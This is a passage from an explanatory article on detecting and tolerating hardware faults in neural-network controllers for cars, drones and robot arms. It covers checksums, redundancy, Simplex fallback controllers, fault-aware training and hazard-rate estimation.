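| Row of the product | Computed entries | Plain sum (predicted) | Weighted sum (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19, 22 | 41 (41) | 63 (63) |
| Second | 59, 50 | 109 (93) | 159 (143) |

Both sums for the second row are off by 16. An error in its second entry would have changed the weighted sum by 32, so the first entry is wrong. Subtracting 16 from 59 restores the correct value, 43. This works when a row contains only one error.

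Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the plain row check takes about 50 million additions and multiplications. The actual overhead is higher, partly because the chip has to move more data. Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 12 per cent on an accelerator. Titopoulos and colleagues designed a single check for a whole attention layer, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each piece of the input affects the others. The check increased the simulated chip's area by up to 5.3 per cent and its energy use by less than 1.9 per cent, not counting memory.

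When Titopoulos and colleagues flipped one random bit in the circuits, the check detected 96.9 to 98.9 per cent of the faults. Another 0.6 to 2.7 per cent were false positives, probably because the flip hit the checking circuit. In at most about half a per cent of cases, the check missed a wrong attention result.

### Small errors hidden by rounding

With whole numbers, the actual and predicted sums match exactly unless there has been an error. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the two sums differ slightly even when the chip is working correctly. The program therefore has to ignore differences below some threshold, so it misses errors smaller than that.

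In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured this limit for bfloat16. The usual formula gives no valid threshold for large matrices in that format. Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random matrices on a healthy graphics processor, recorded the differences, and used them to estimate a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. The table shows how often the check detected bits flipped in the finished product with this threshold, based on 200 trials for each figure.

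| Flipped bits | One flip | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Four highest fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Three lowest fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

The check caught an average of 76 per cent of single flips in the exponent, below the 90 per cent goal Khosla set before collecting data. Some of the misses were probably flips that turned an exponent bit from 1 to 0, which shrinks an entry almost to nothing and so causes an error only about as large as the entry itself. Flips in the lowest fraction bits changed an entry by no more than about 3 per cent, which a controller might well tolerate. The check missed most flips in the higher fraction bits, which changed an entry by up to 49 per cent.

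Gao and colleagues report better results. Their program sets the threshold for each pair of matrices using the largest, smallest and average values. In their tests, it detected every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 numbers and gave no false alarms. The two studies used different chips, matrices and thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the method. Gao and colleagues also note that a check can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller if it runs before the chip rounds the result to 16 bits.

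Real defects are harder to detect than these tests suggest. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes checksums on machines known to compute wrong results. The check raised frequent alarms on only one machine and few or none on the others. This may be partly because the alarm threshold was too high. It came from a worst-case formula, and Gao and colleagues found that such formulas can give thresholds at least 10,000 times larger than normal rounding errors. The machines were training a language model, so the result does not show how often the check would fail in a car.

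A product check also detects a wrong stored weight if it uses weight totals saved before the fault, because the actual and predicted sums then differ. If the program instead adds up the weights during operation, both sums include the wrong weight and still match. Using saved totals also reduces the computation needed for the check.

### Running the calculation twice

Running the program on two circuits in parallel and comparing the results adds almost no delay, but according to *VAP*, it uses considerably more energy and silicon. Running the program twice on one circuit saves silicon, but it takes much longer and can miss a permanent defect that corrupts both results in the same way.

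Comparing circuits' outputs can detect errors of any size if healthy circuits agree to the last bit. Khosla repeated 44 calculations, including a transformer block, on one graphics processor and got identical results every time, but warns that this may not hold for other hardware or software.

Both copies can also be wrong in the same way. In *SafeDM*'s example, a voltage drop affects two processor cores at once. If both are at the same point in the program, they may make the same error and still agree. *SafeDM* therefore proposes a circuit that monitors whether the two cores are handling data and instructions that differ enough to prevent this. Two circuits that read the same stored weights have a similar problem, because a wrong weight gives both the same wrong answer.

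Jha, Cui and colleagues argue in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* that full duplication is often too expensive for a car. Their alternative, DiverseAV, gives redundant copies of the driving software different sensor data. For example, one copy could process the odd-numbered frames and the other the even-numbered ones. Because the scene changes little from one moment to the next, the two copies' commands should be close, but they won't be identical, so the program has to allow for some difference when comparing them.

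Another option is to compare the outputs of networks with different designs. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) describes this approach, called N-version programming, as promising. A wrong weight in one network leaves the others unchanged. However, different networks sometimes disagree about an ordinary scene, so a disagreement does not prove that one of them is faulty.

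### Comparing successive outputs

Another check, which takes less computation, compares each output with the previous one, as the detectors in the drone studies did. If the steering commands are 2.0, 2.1 and then 14 degrees, the program can block the 14-degree command before it reaches the wheels.

Comparing each command with the previous one works better for detecting transient faults than wrong stored weights. Suppose a wrong weight adds 5 degrees to every command. The first wrong command differs sharply from the one before, but the next differs from it by only a fraction of a degree. If the program ignores the first jump as a glitch, the check won't flag the fault again. A fault that builds up slowly, such as analog drift, may never cause a jump large enough to detect. A sudden change can also be correct, for example when the car brakes because a child runs into the road.

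### Self-tests at start-up and between tasks

In a self-test, the computer runs a saved image through the network and compares the output with a saved answer. A delivery drone could do this before each take-off. The test can detect wrong weights and permanent defects, but masking may hide the error for any one image, so the test needs several images that use different parts of the network.

A start-up self-test cannot detect a transient fault that happens later. A test run on a cold morning may also miss a defect that appears only when the drone's chip is hot. Google's pre-deployment tests missed most of its defective machines, so a short start-up test would probably miss many defective chips too.

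Testing during operation shortens the delay. If a car's network makes 30 passes a second and uses one of them to test itself on a saved image, it loses about 3 per cent of its decisions. A wrong weight that affects the test result can then stay undetected for up to a second. That delay would be short enough for many hazards ahead of the car, but too long for the steering fault in the earlier example.

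### Checking behaviour against physics

If two cars are 40 metres apart and both travelling at 20 metres a second, they should still be about 40 metres apart a tenth of a second later. A sensor reading of 43 metres suggests a fault. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor built on this principle for a simulated cruise-control system.

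The program, called an interval observer, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each car's position, speed and acceleration. Every 0.1 seconds, it calculates the range of commands the neural network could give for inputs within these limits, and raises an alarm if the actual command is outside that range. Each time, it also uses the equations of motion to predict a range for the next distance between the cars, then compares the measured distance with that range.

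Lan and colleagues tested only faults in sensor outputs and actuators. When a fault changed the acceleration command by up to 0.3, the command check detected it. An older method of calculating the range gave wider limits and missed the fault. In another test, where the reported position of the car ahead was wrong by up to 5 metres, the network's command hardly changed, so the command check missed the fault, but the distance check detected it.

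The same monitor might detect some internal faults. A wrong weight that adds 0.3 to the command would look much like the actuator fault if the monitor calculates its range from an undamaged copy of the weights. If it uses the same damaged weights as the controller, the range shifts with the wrong command. The distance check would probably not help, because a car that correctly executes a wrong command still obeys the laws of physics. Lan and colleagues also compare the predicted motion with safety limits, which could reveal a dangerous command whatever its cause, though possibly only when the margin was nearly gone.

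The range calculation took an average of 0.006 seconds per step, but the network had only three hidden layers of ten units. An exact calculation would be far harder for a network with millions of weights. The simulated sensors also had very little noise, which allowed much tighter limits than a real car's sensors would.

### Crashes and plausible errors

A crash is the easiest fault to detect. The driving program restarts a timer after every decision, and if the timer runs out, a separate circuit raises an alarm. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, a car that makes 30 decisions a second would miss about three before the alarm. Crashes and freezes were almost four times as common as silently corrupted commands in Jha and colleagues' random tests, so the timer would detect most of the faults that had a visible effect.

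An infinite value should also be easy to detect, but programming mistakes can hide it. Khosla's first analysis program checked only whether a difference was larger than the threshold. This check returned "no" for values that were not finite numbers, so the program counted some of the largest errors as undetected. This lowered the measured detection rate by as much as 14 percentage points.

A small error is much harder to detect because it looks like normal variation. Suppose the steering angles from two differently designed networks differ by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A fault that adds 3 degrees to one of the angles is obvious in a single frame. If the fault adds only 0.3 degrees, the program has to average the difference over many frames to detect it.

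| Alarm threshold | Frames to average | Time at 30 frames a second | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 25 | 0.8 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| 5 standard deviations | 70 | 2.3 seconds | about 47 days |

The stricter threshold nearly eliminates false alarms, but detection then takes longer than the 1.32 seconds that Zhao and colleagues' simulated car typically took to leave its lane to the right. The calculation also assumes that the difference varies independently from frame to frame, but a difficult bend could make the networks disagree for many frames in a row, which would cause more false alarms.

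### The cost of false alarms

False alarms add up quickly in a large network. OpenVLA-OFT has 228 weight matrices in the parts that generate its movements. At 2.5 passes a second, a check with one false alarm per million matrix products would stop the arm about every half hour, even if it worked as well on this network as in Khosla's tests.

A robot arm behind a fence loses only a little time when it stops needlessly, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a drone that makes an emergency landing may come down on a road or in water. A car with one dangerous internal fault every 10,000 hours and one false alarm every 10 hours would stop needlessly 1,000 times for each real fault. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a crash, the false alarms would cause at least as many crashes as the faults would have caused without a detector. None of these detection studies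 measured how often needless stops or landings lead to accidents.

Repeating a suspicious calculation before the machine reacts can prevent needless stops, but *VAP* warns that this can cause long delays when a machine often encounters unusual situations. If the second result differs from the first, a transient fault is likely, and the program can use the new result if it passes the check. If the results are identical and the check fails again, the cause could be a permanent defect, a wrong stored weight or harmless rounding. The program then has to verify the stored weights or repeat the calculation on a different circuit, and a car close to the edge of its lane may not have time for either.

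## Keeping control despite the damage

When a check raises an alarm, a machine may not have time to identify the fault. It must either keep moving under the damaged network or hand control to something else. Continuing with the damaged network is safer the better it tolerates wrong numbers, and engineers can improve that tolerance before the network goes into service.

### Training a network to tolerate faults

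Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, often half, at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any single one. Researchers use it mainly to stop networks from memorising their training examples, but it also prepares a network for units that fail, and it probably helped AlexNet's dense layers tolerate damage.

Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, tried this on a tiny network with two hidden layers of ten units. Each unit ran on its own cheap microcontroller, so unplugging a board removed one unit. With three units off, the network's average squared error rose by 18 per cent if it had trained with dropout and by 144 per cent if it had not. With five off, the increases were 49 and 437 per cent. With all units working, dropout raised the error by about 11 per cent. With seven off, the error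 nearly tripled even with dropout, although the paper's conclusions describe the effect of losing four to seven units as an acceptable 10 to 30 per cent. The task used made-up data, and using one board per unit would be hard to scale up. At up to a watt per board, the two layers of 40 units in the PR2 arm's network could need 80 watts.

Training with injected errors covers more kinds of fault than dropout, which only sets a unit's output to zero. A faulty unit may output an enormous number. *FAT* (2020) adds a layer that holds some activations at a fixed wrong value during training. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) flips random bits in the stored weights before each training pass, then applies the resulting correction to the intact weights. It also keeps all weights within a narrow range, which makes the network rely on more of them. BERRY, the training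 method for drones, also uses flipped bits.

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, applied fault-aware training to two small image classifiers. When a 1 per cent loss of accuracy was allowed, one tolerated over 50 per cent more bit flips than its ordinary version, and the other tolerated three times as many. Neither lost accuracy when there were no faults. But the researchers had to leave flips in the 32-bit sums and biases out of the training, because those flips caused errors so large that training became unstable. They assumed that hardware would protect those numbers and the chip's control logic.

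Each network in that test also trained with exactly the number of faults it later faced. *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks do best at the error rate they trained for. Such training raised the recognition rate from 62.2 to 81.5 per cent when 15 per cent of bits were wrong. A car's network runs without faults nearly all the time, so its designer would not want to give up much accuracy in normal operation to prepare for a rare emergency.

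The method has other drawbacks. According to *ESupNNet* (2026), engineers have to retrain the whole network, which takes a lot of energy if it is large, and they can't install a network that has already passed its tests as it is. *SANAI* (2026) adds that error-aware training cannot recover the original weights. A tolerant network still contains every wrong weight, so each new fault leaves it able to tolerate fewer further faults until the memory is repaired.

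### Protecting the most sensitive weights

Protecting only the weights whose corruption would do the most harm takes fewer resources than protecting them all, but the designer has to identify them first. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) does this by working backwards from the network's output, dividing each unit's relevance score among its inputs according to how much each added to the unit's sum. If a unit has a score of 0.8 and a sum of 2.0, an input that contributed 1.5 gets 0.6 and one that contributed 0.5 gets 0.2. The method uses these scores to rank the weights, then stores three copies of the highest-ranked ones.

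AlexNet's weights take up 242 megabytes, so keeping three copies of every weight would take an extra 484 megabytes. Soroush and colleagues wanted to keep the loss of accuracy within 5 per cent when one bit in 10,000 was wrong. This took 21 per cent more memory when they chose which weights to protect by size, and about 1 per cent more when they chose by relevance.

The test was probably too easy. The algorithm Soroush and colleagues describe flips bits only in the selected weights, which have spare copies that can correct the error by majority vote. It also always flips the exponent bit worth 64, which shrinks a typical weight almost to zero. Most of AlexNet's layers tolerate that well.

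*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) describes language models in which each weight is a single bit. With one bit in ten wrong, protecting the most critical 5 per cent of weights almost restored one model's accuracy. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because it assumes the designer can protect individual weights scattered across the memory. A flipped bit also cannot make a one-bit weight enormous, as it can in some other formats, so those formats might need a larger share of weights protected.

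Protecting 3.1 per cent of the weights helped one robot controller, but the same approach failed on π0, so some networks may have no small set of critical weights. Where the approach works, the check bits need not take up extra memory. *SANAI* stores them in the weights of layers that tolerate small changes and uses them to protect the high bits of weights in the most fragile layers.

### Two or three copies

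If two copies of a weight differ, the computer cannot tell which is wrong. With three copies, it can take a majority vote. If they contain 0101, 1101 and 0101, the vote gives 0101. The same applies to whole computers. Two may be enough for a car if a separate system can stop it when the computers' outputs differ. A drone has to keep flying, so it needs a third computer or a fallback controller.

Voting works best when the copies fail independently. Suppose each of three computers has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a trip. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But if 1 per cent of each computer's failures come from something all three share, such as a power supply, the chance that all three fail together from that cause is ten in a million, about three times as high.

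All three computers can also fail together if they load the same corrupted weight. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that ordinary copies remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design mistakes, and they prefer redundancy that uses different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

Three copies of the weights do not protect against a faulty multiplier, and a fault in the voting circuit can spoil a correct result. *ESupNNet* warns that voting can also reduce performance on graphics processors. Triplicating a whole computer takes roughly three times the hardware and energy. The weight of the extra hardware matters even more on a small drone, and the DJI Spark would have lost most of its safe flight distance.

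### Spreading the work over many units

Another approach is to have many units share each job, so that none is essential. In *Efficient and Robust Control with Spikes that Constrain Free Energy*, Urbano, Lanillos and Keemink (2026) simulated a spiking controller for a swarm of three drones. The network estimates each drone's position and speed, and uses the estimate to set the force on the drone. A unit fires only when its spike would reduce a combined error, which measures how far the estimate is from the sensor readings and from the target. If that unit is dead, the error grows a little more until another unit fires and reduces it.

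In a 30-second test, the researchers introduced faults one after another and left them in place. They made the units noisier, varied the strength of some connections by up to 10 per cent, silenced a quarter of the units after 18 seconds, and finally slowed the signals. The drones kept following their moving targets, but with a larger error. The surviving units fired more often to make up for the lost ones.

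These drones were only points moving in a plane with air friction, so they could not tip over or fall. The failed units also produced no output. The test did not include units stuck in the "on" state, which would keep pushing the estimate in one direction, so that the working units would have to counteract them.

Liu, Harkin and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Repairing Mobile Robotic Car using Astrocyte-Neuron Networks*, built a real robot car with just two spiking neurons, one for the wheels on each side. Each neuron had ten synapses, or input connections, which passed on incoming spikes with a certain probability. A circuit modelled on an astrocyte, a type of brain cell that surrounds synapses, connected the two neurons.

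When a neuron fires, it sends out a signal that lowers the probability that its own synapses will pass on a spike. It also stimulates the astrocyte, which raises this probability at the synapses of both neurons. In the healthy car, these two effects balance at a probability of about 0.25. If some of the right neuron's synapses fail, it fires less and lowers its own probabilities less. The left neuron still keeps the astrocyte active, so the right neuron's healthy synapses pass on more spikes.

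Liu and colleagues imitated faults by reducing a synapse's probability to 0.1. The last column of the table is a calculation from their readings.

| Faulty synapses out of ten | Probability at healthy synapses | Average number of spikes passed on if all ten synapses receive one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 2.5 to 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

With two faulty synapses, the car still drove straight. With four, the power to one side occasionally dropped by half for up to about five seconds. With eight, the two healthy synapses could not make up for the loss. The neuron's firing rate fell from about 7 to 5 spikes a second, close to the rate predicted in the table, and the car could no longer drive straight.

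Five seconds of reduced power on one side may be harmless for a slow robot, but a similar error in a car's steering would take it out of its lane. The experiment also did not test faults in the astrocyte, which was the largest part of the circuit. If the astrocyte failed, the car would lose its means of repair.

Neither result carries over easily to a large network. The robot car's ten synapses all did the same job, so strengthening some could make up for the loss of others. In AlexNet's first layer, strengthening the remaining filters would not restore the vertical edges that only a deleted filter detected. Urbano and colleagues derived their connections from the equations of motion, but no such equations exist for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. In related tests, they also used 100 to 400 units to control three drones whose positions and speeds can be described by only 12 numbers.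 These designs seem better suited to the small controllers that keep a machine stable than to the large network that decides where it goes.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

If the network can't tolerate the fault, another controller has to take over. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A neural controller normally steers the machine, a simpler fallback controller stands ready, and a switch selects which one is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do everything the neural controller does. It may only be able to stop the car safely, which makes it much easier to verify.

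The switch has to act while the fallback can still save the machine. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can always avoid an accident. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, do this for a simulated rover whose fallback starts by braking as hard as it can. The rover is in a recoverable state if

distance to nearest obstacle ≥ 0.2 + v² / 3.2 + 0.01

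where distances are in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The 0.2 is the gap the rover must keep, v² / 3.2 is its braking distance at 1.6 m/s², and the 0.01 allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams.

At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the rover needs 0.41 metres. Suppose it is 0.45 metres from a wall and the network commands it to keep going. The switch simulates the next tenth of a second, which would leave the rover 0.37 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time. The switch rejects the command and the fallback brakes at once, stopping the rover 0.25 metres from the wall.

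This rule blocks a dangerous command whether the cause is a flipped bit, poor training or an unusual scene, so it does not need to detect an internal fault. But it allows wrong commands that keep the rover in the recoverable region, so a rover with a bad weight could keep driving in circles without being stopped.

The region is harder to calculate for more complicated machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) calculates it from the equations of motion for a pendulum that must balance upright. For a rover in a less predictable setting, the paper uses a simpler safety envelope, which can limit how fast the rover moves and how close it gets to obstacles. The computer can also calculate every state the machine could soon reach, but this may take too long on a small processor.

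If the region of states treated as recoverable is too small, the fallback controller takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system with several fallback controllers, each able to recover from different states. Engineers do most of the calculation in advance, and the robot adapts the regions to its current situation. In tests on a real wheeled robot, a fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 1 metre of its path.

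The switch also needs the machine's position. Phan and colleagues assume this is available, but in a driverless car the damaged network itself may supply the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the rule could then allow an unsafe speed. Perception Simplex, an earlier system that Bansal and colleagues build on, therefore uses a conventional geometric method to find obstacles in laser-scanner data. The method is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, so the guarantee holds only up to a certain speed.

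Perception Simplex could override the network only by bringing the car to a full stop. The 2026 version first sends the network the limits that its command broke and requests a new command. If that is also unsafe, the car carries out the safety system's own action. A second attempt might succeed if the fault was transient, but a wrong stored weight would still affect the new command, and the attempt takes time.

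The new version also lets the safety system use the network's lane detection, although doing so normally breaks the rule against relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues analyse a case in which lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. In openpilot's Supercombo, the two share their early layers, so a diagram showing them as separate functions would be misleading.

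### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. Neural Simplex can return control to the network automatically. The simulated rover must first be at least 0.81 metres from any obstacle, a requirement that stops the two controllers from swapping back and forth.

While the fallback is driving, the network still outputs commands, but the rover does not carry them out. The program simulates what each command would have done and adjusts the network's weights, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

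In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 steps, updating the network once per step. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before the updates, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. But at a tenth of a second per step, the updates took almost two hours of fallback driving. After the first 20,000 updates, or 33 minutes, the network still proposed an unrecoverable command in 79 runs.

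This method therefore improves a network over many trips rather than repairing it quickly. Phan and colleagues also did not test it on a network with an internal fault. Retraining might make the network rely less on a weight with a stuck bit, but a defective arithmetic unit could corrupt the weight updates.

The rover returns control to the network based only on the free space around it. A network with a permanent fault would therefore regain control as soon as the rover reached open floor, and the switch would have to catch the network's next dangerous command as well. After a suspected hardware fault, it would be safer to keep the fallback in charge until the weights and circuits have also passed a check.

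### Hardware that both controllers share

Simplex assumes that the fallback and the switch still work after the neural controller fails. Nesti and colleagues ran all three on one chip, with a program called a hypervisor keeping them apart. Each side had its own processors and memory areas. If the neural side freezes, misses a deadline or comes under cyberattack, the fallback can still take over.

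A hypervisor cannot protect the fallback controller from a physical fault in hardware that both controllers share. If the chip's supply voltage drops or its clock stops, both can fail at the same time. Nesti and colleagues designed their system mainly for untrustworthy software, and they point out that separate computers add size, weight and power consumption. Sharing one chip is a reasonable trade-off for a small rover, but it does not protect against internal faults that stop the whole chip.

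*S3A* (2012) describes System-Level Simplex, which moves the fallback and the switch to a separate reprogrammable chip. NASA's F-15 similarly ran its safety monitors on a different system from the neural networks. The separated systems may still share a battery, a cooling fan or the cable to the brakes. To test for this, engineers would have to cut off each shared part in turn while the machine is running and check whether the fallback still takes over.

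The fallback can also fail unnoticed, because the machine rarely uses it. A car could run it continuously and compare its output with a known answer, or have it apply the brakes gently before each trip. The switch needs at least as much attention, since every command passes through it and a fault there could block commands from a working network.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design in which the machine can return at any time to the last safe path it calculated. A car that stored this path on a separate steering and brake computer could still follow it after the main computer failed. However, the path would soon be out of date and would not account for a vehicle that had since moved into the way.

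### Safe reactions for a car, a drone and an arm

A car can usually make itself safe by stopping, but it has to keep steering until it does. On a bend with a radius of 800 metres, a car that braked in a straight line for 93.5 metres would stop about 5.5 metres to the side of its path, more than the width of a lane. The fallback must therefore be able to detect the lane. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in traffic, but requires the car to detect vehicles beside and behind it.

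A plane cannot stop in the air. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings and pulls the nose up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A small drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts and it can measure its position. If the failed companion computer also supplied the position, the microcontroller can keep the drone level but cannot stop the wind from carrying it away. Landing slowly may then be best, though descending from 60 metres at 2 metres a second takes half a minute, during which the drone still has to avoid people and water. Cutting the motors would be quicker, but the drone would hit the ground at up to 34 metres a second.

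A robot arm that is holding a load should not lose power, because the arm could sag and the gripper could open. Brakes on the joints can hold the arm still, and a gripper that stays closed without power can keep hold of the load. But if the arm is pressing someone against a table with 200 newtons, locking the joints may keep up the pressure. The fallback could use a separate force sensor to decide whether to hold still or back away slowly.

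The recoverable region has to take all this into account. A drone over a lake with one minute of battery left may be stable but have nowhere to land, so the switch should act before the drone flies that far.

### When reloading the weights helps

Once the machine is safe, or while the fallback controls it, the computer can try to repair the network. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a program typically loads the network's weights into main memory only once. The computer therefore has to reload a corrupted weight deliberately. If the stored copy is intact, reloading fixes even errors that memory with check bits can detect but not correct.

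The time needed to reload the weights depends on the size of the network. If storage delivers 2 gigabytes a second, reloading the 7 gigabytes of a network the size of OpenVLA takes 3.5 seconds. A car at 33.5 metres a second would travel 117 metres in that time. A checksum could narrow the error down to one small block, which the computer could replace in a few milliseconds. The computer could also keep a spare copy of the weights in memory and switch to that.

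Reloading the weights does not fix a permanent defect. If a memory bit is stuck at 1, the computer reads back a 1 even after writing the correct 0, so it has to store that weight somewhere else. If the defect is in a multiplier, the weights were never wrong, and the computer has to stop using that circuit or move the network to another chip.

Such a defect may cause errors only under certain heat or electrical stress, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also notes, so a successful test after reloading does not rule it out. A car that reloads its weights at the roadside may pass the test while its chip is cool, then develop the same fault again on the motorway. The car should therefore keep a record of the fault even after a restart and, if the fault returns, leave the network switched off until a technician has replaced the chip.

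## From fault rates to a safety claim

Detectors, fallback controllers and reloaded weights each stop some faults from causing harm. Before a maker can claim that its machine is safe enough, it has to estimate how many faults will get past all of them.

### Multiplying the chances

For each type of fault, the estimate is a product of four numbers:

hazard rate = r × a × s × m

Here r is how often the fault occurs, a is the chance that it changes the machine's action, s is the chance that the situation makes that action dangerous, and m is the chance that no safeguard catches it in time. Adding the results for all fault types gives the total. Engineers usually express the rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation.

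All the numbers in this example, for a driverless car, are invented.

| Type of fault | Rate (FIT) | Changes the action | Situation is dangerous | No safeguard catches it | Hazards (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief arithmetic error | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Wrong stored weight | 50 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Defective circuit | 40 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 8.0 |
| Total | 1,090 | | | | 8.6 |

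If 4,000 of these cars each drove ten hours a day, an internal fault would cause a hazard somewhere in the fleet about once every eight years.

Defective circuits make up less than 4 per cent of the faults but cause 93 per cent of the hazards, mainly because they are still there when a dangerous moment comes. Doubling the rate of brief errors would raise the total only from 8.6 to 8.7 FIT.

The most uncertain number in the table is probably the chance that the safeguards miss a defective circuit. Most detection studies flip bits at random, and checksums raised frequent alarms on only one of the machines already known to compute wrong results. The total would be 1.4 FIT if the safeguards missed 5 per cent of defects and 16.6 FIT if they missed all of them. The rate of defects in cars is also unknown, but Google's data give a starting point. If one chip in 1,000 starts to corrupt data silently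 within 50,000 hours of use, the average rate is 20 FIT per chip.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of all faults cause large errors that are always dangerous and always caught, and the other half cause small errors that are harmless and always missed. Half the faults are dangerous and half are missed, so multiplying these averages gives an estimate that a quarter of faults cause hazards, but none do. If the safeguards missed the dangerous faults instead, the true share would be half. Schmedding and colleagues found a tendency in this worse direction, since openpilot handed over to the driver less often when the faults were more harmful. A maker therefore has to measure m on dangerous faults, which few studies have done.

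### What a test without hazards can establish

Jha and colleagues saw no hazards in about 5,000 random injections. If the true chance of a hazard were p per injection, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 would be (1 - p)^5000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/5000, or 0.06 per cent, so the test rules out higher values of p with 95 per cent confidence. For any large test without a hazard, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on p at the same confidence.

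The limit applies only to the mixture of faults and scenes tested. For the 2,400 runs with bit flips in processor instructions, the limit is about 0.13 per cent. Only about 46 of those flips silently changed a command, so the chance that such a change is dangerous could still be as high as 6 per cent. The calculation also wrongly treats every run as an independent sample of real driving, when the thousands of runs came from a handful of simulated scenarios.

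The number of runs a maker needs depends on how often the fault occurs. If brief errors occur at 1,000 FIT, keeping hazards below 10 FIT means each error must have less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a hazard. Showing this takes 300 runs without a hazard. For a processor that produces a million wrong results per billion hours, slightly more than the median for Google's defective processors, it would take 300,000 runs.

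Collecting this evidence on real roads is much slower. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet stays below 10 FIT takes 300 million hours of driving with no hazard from an internal fault. The 4,000 cars in the example would need about 20 years.

Jha and colleagues estimated that simulating a list of 98,400 faults one by one would have taken 615 days, while their targeted search took less than four hours. Of the faults the search selected, 82 per cent caused hazards, but this figure measures how well the search predicts hazards, not how often hardware would produce such faults.

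A maker can combine the two methods. Suppose a search finds that dangerous moments make up 1 per cent of driving, and the maker then injects 3,000 random faults at those moments without causing a hazard. The chance of a hazard per fault at such a moment is below 0.1 per cent, so these moments add less than 0.001 percentage points to the overall chance. Injecting faults at random times would take 300,000 runs to reach the same limit. The combined method is weaker for the other 99 per cent of driving, where the search may have overlooked a kind of danger.

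### Simulation, test rigs and particle beams

Purely simulated tests are cheap and repeatable, and they let researchers see exactly which number was wrong. But the result depends on where in the system they measure it. Jha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which up to 20 per cent of faults silently corrupted the output of a perception network. In their own tests of the whole driving system, 1.93 per cent of faults corrupted a command. Using 20 per cent in the formula as the chance of a changed action would overestimate the risk about tenfold.

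Hardware-in-the-loop tests run the driving software on a real embedded computer, as Yuan and Kurdahi did for FaultGene, published in October 2026. A workstation simulates the traffic and sends up to six camera streams over a network cable to the computer, which sends back driving commands 100 times a second. Delays and scheduling problems on the real chip therefore affect the car, whereas a pure simulation could miss them. Software still creates the faults, by flipping bits in the processor's registers.

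Each kind of fault needs a test scenario, and FaultGene writes these automatically. Its language model takes an ordinary scenario, such as overtaking, and a description of the fault, including its start time and severity. It then writes a new scenario as program code. About 89 per cent of its scenarios ran properly for a conventional chain of driving modules, compared with 55 per cent for a language model without FaultGene's special training.

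Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing one type of fault takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. Each run still takes 12 minutes, so the total for 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault falls from 440 hours to about 203. The 300,000 random runs would take one rig almost seven years, or a hundred rigs about 25 days. They estimate that a rig costs less than $5,000, so this is expensive but possible. The 3,000 runs at dangerous moments would take one rig 25 days.

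FaultGene's failure rates should not go into the formula without adjustment. While building its training examples, Yuan and Kurdahi kept only scenarios in which the fault visibly made the driving worse. If a fault had too little effect, the feedback could lead to different timing or a more severe fault. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes failures more common than they would be on an ordinary drive. The rates also depend on how the scenarios are written. With 10 per cent of camera frames missing, the car completed 54.6 per cent of overtaking tests in handwritten scenarios and 62.3 per cent in FaultGene's. The same problem would affect tests with bit flips, which, unlike missing frames, are internal faults.

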